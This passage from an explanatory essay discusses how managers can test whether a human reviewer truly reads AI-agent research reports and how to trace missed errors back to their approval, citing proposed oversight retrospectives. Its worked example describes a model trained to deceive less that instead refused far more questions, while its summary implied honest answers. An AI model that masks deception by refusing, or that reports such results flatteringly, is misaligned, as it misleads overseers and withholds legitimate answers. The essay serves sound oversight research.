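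1. **What did the model do instead of deceiving?** Someone who had read only the summary would probably guess that it answered honestly. In fact it gave 100 fewer honest answers and refused 190 more questions. Among the questions it did answer, the deceptive share fell only from 31% to 20%.
2. **How do you know that any extra training wouldn't have had the same effect?** The methods section describes a second copy of the model, which the agent trained for just as long on unrelated text. That copy still deceived on 29% of the questions. "There was a control group" would be too vague to count, because anyone could guess it.
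3. **Why did the agent run the test on the trained model twice?** According to the log, a server crashed after 310 questions, and the agent started again. The model had deceived on 13% of those questions, so there is no sign that the agent threw away a bad result.

The answers are in the results, the methods and the log, so the researcher's mistakes would also show which parts he had skipped. If the team expects reviewers to check only the results and methods before approving, a wrong answer about the log shouldn't count against him.

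Before using the questions, the expert should try them on a colleague who has seen only the summary and drop any that the colleague can answer. An AI model with access to the files could answer all three within seconds, so the researcher has to answer without one. He can reopen the report, since few people remember every figure in forty reports, but if the 200 refusals surprise him, he probably missed them the first time. The questions must also change with each report, or he will learn to look up only the refusals.

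Even if he answers the first question correctly, he may not have judged the claim properly. He may have seen the refusals and approved the report anyway, so the expert should also ask why he approved it. He might reply that the team only wanted fewer deceptive answers and that refusals are harmless. That is a defensible judgement, and the manager can ask him to have the summary mention the refusals. If he has no reply, he understood the table but didn't consider what it meant for the claim.

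### Tracing errors back to their approval

The manager could also wait until errors come to light and then look up who approved the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies do this systematically, through what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, including code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found, when they found them, and how serious the defects were. It would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

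Unlike an audit, this method uses real errors that a reviewer missed. It could also test the signals in the review log, for example by comparing defects in work that people approved quickly with defects in work they reviewed for longer. But reviewers may spend the most time on the riskiest work, which could make long reviews look worse. A thorough review also uncovers more defects, so the company has to count those found during review separately from those found later.

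Chan and colleagues propose several measures of oversight and rate this one as requiring the most effort from companies. They note that people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that such defects may appear only long after publication.

The delay matters a great deal for claims about deception. In the earlier example, reviewer A let through 27 flawed claims and reviewer B let through 90. Suppose people discover 10% of the remaining flaws each year. After one year, they will have found about three of A's and nine of B's, but two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in seven. After three years, they will have found about 7 of A's and 24 of B's, which is convincing evidence that A is the better reviewer, but by then other teams may have built on the flawed claims for years.

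Recent approvals will also look better than old ones, because people have had less time to find the errors in them. If the researcher stopped reading reports six months ago, his record could still appear to be improving. The manager should compare approvals at the same age, for example by counting the errors found within a year of each one. Even then, a low count may only mean that nobody has looked. People are more likely to discover an error in a result that several teams try to use than in one that people cite without trying to repeat it.
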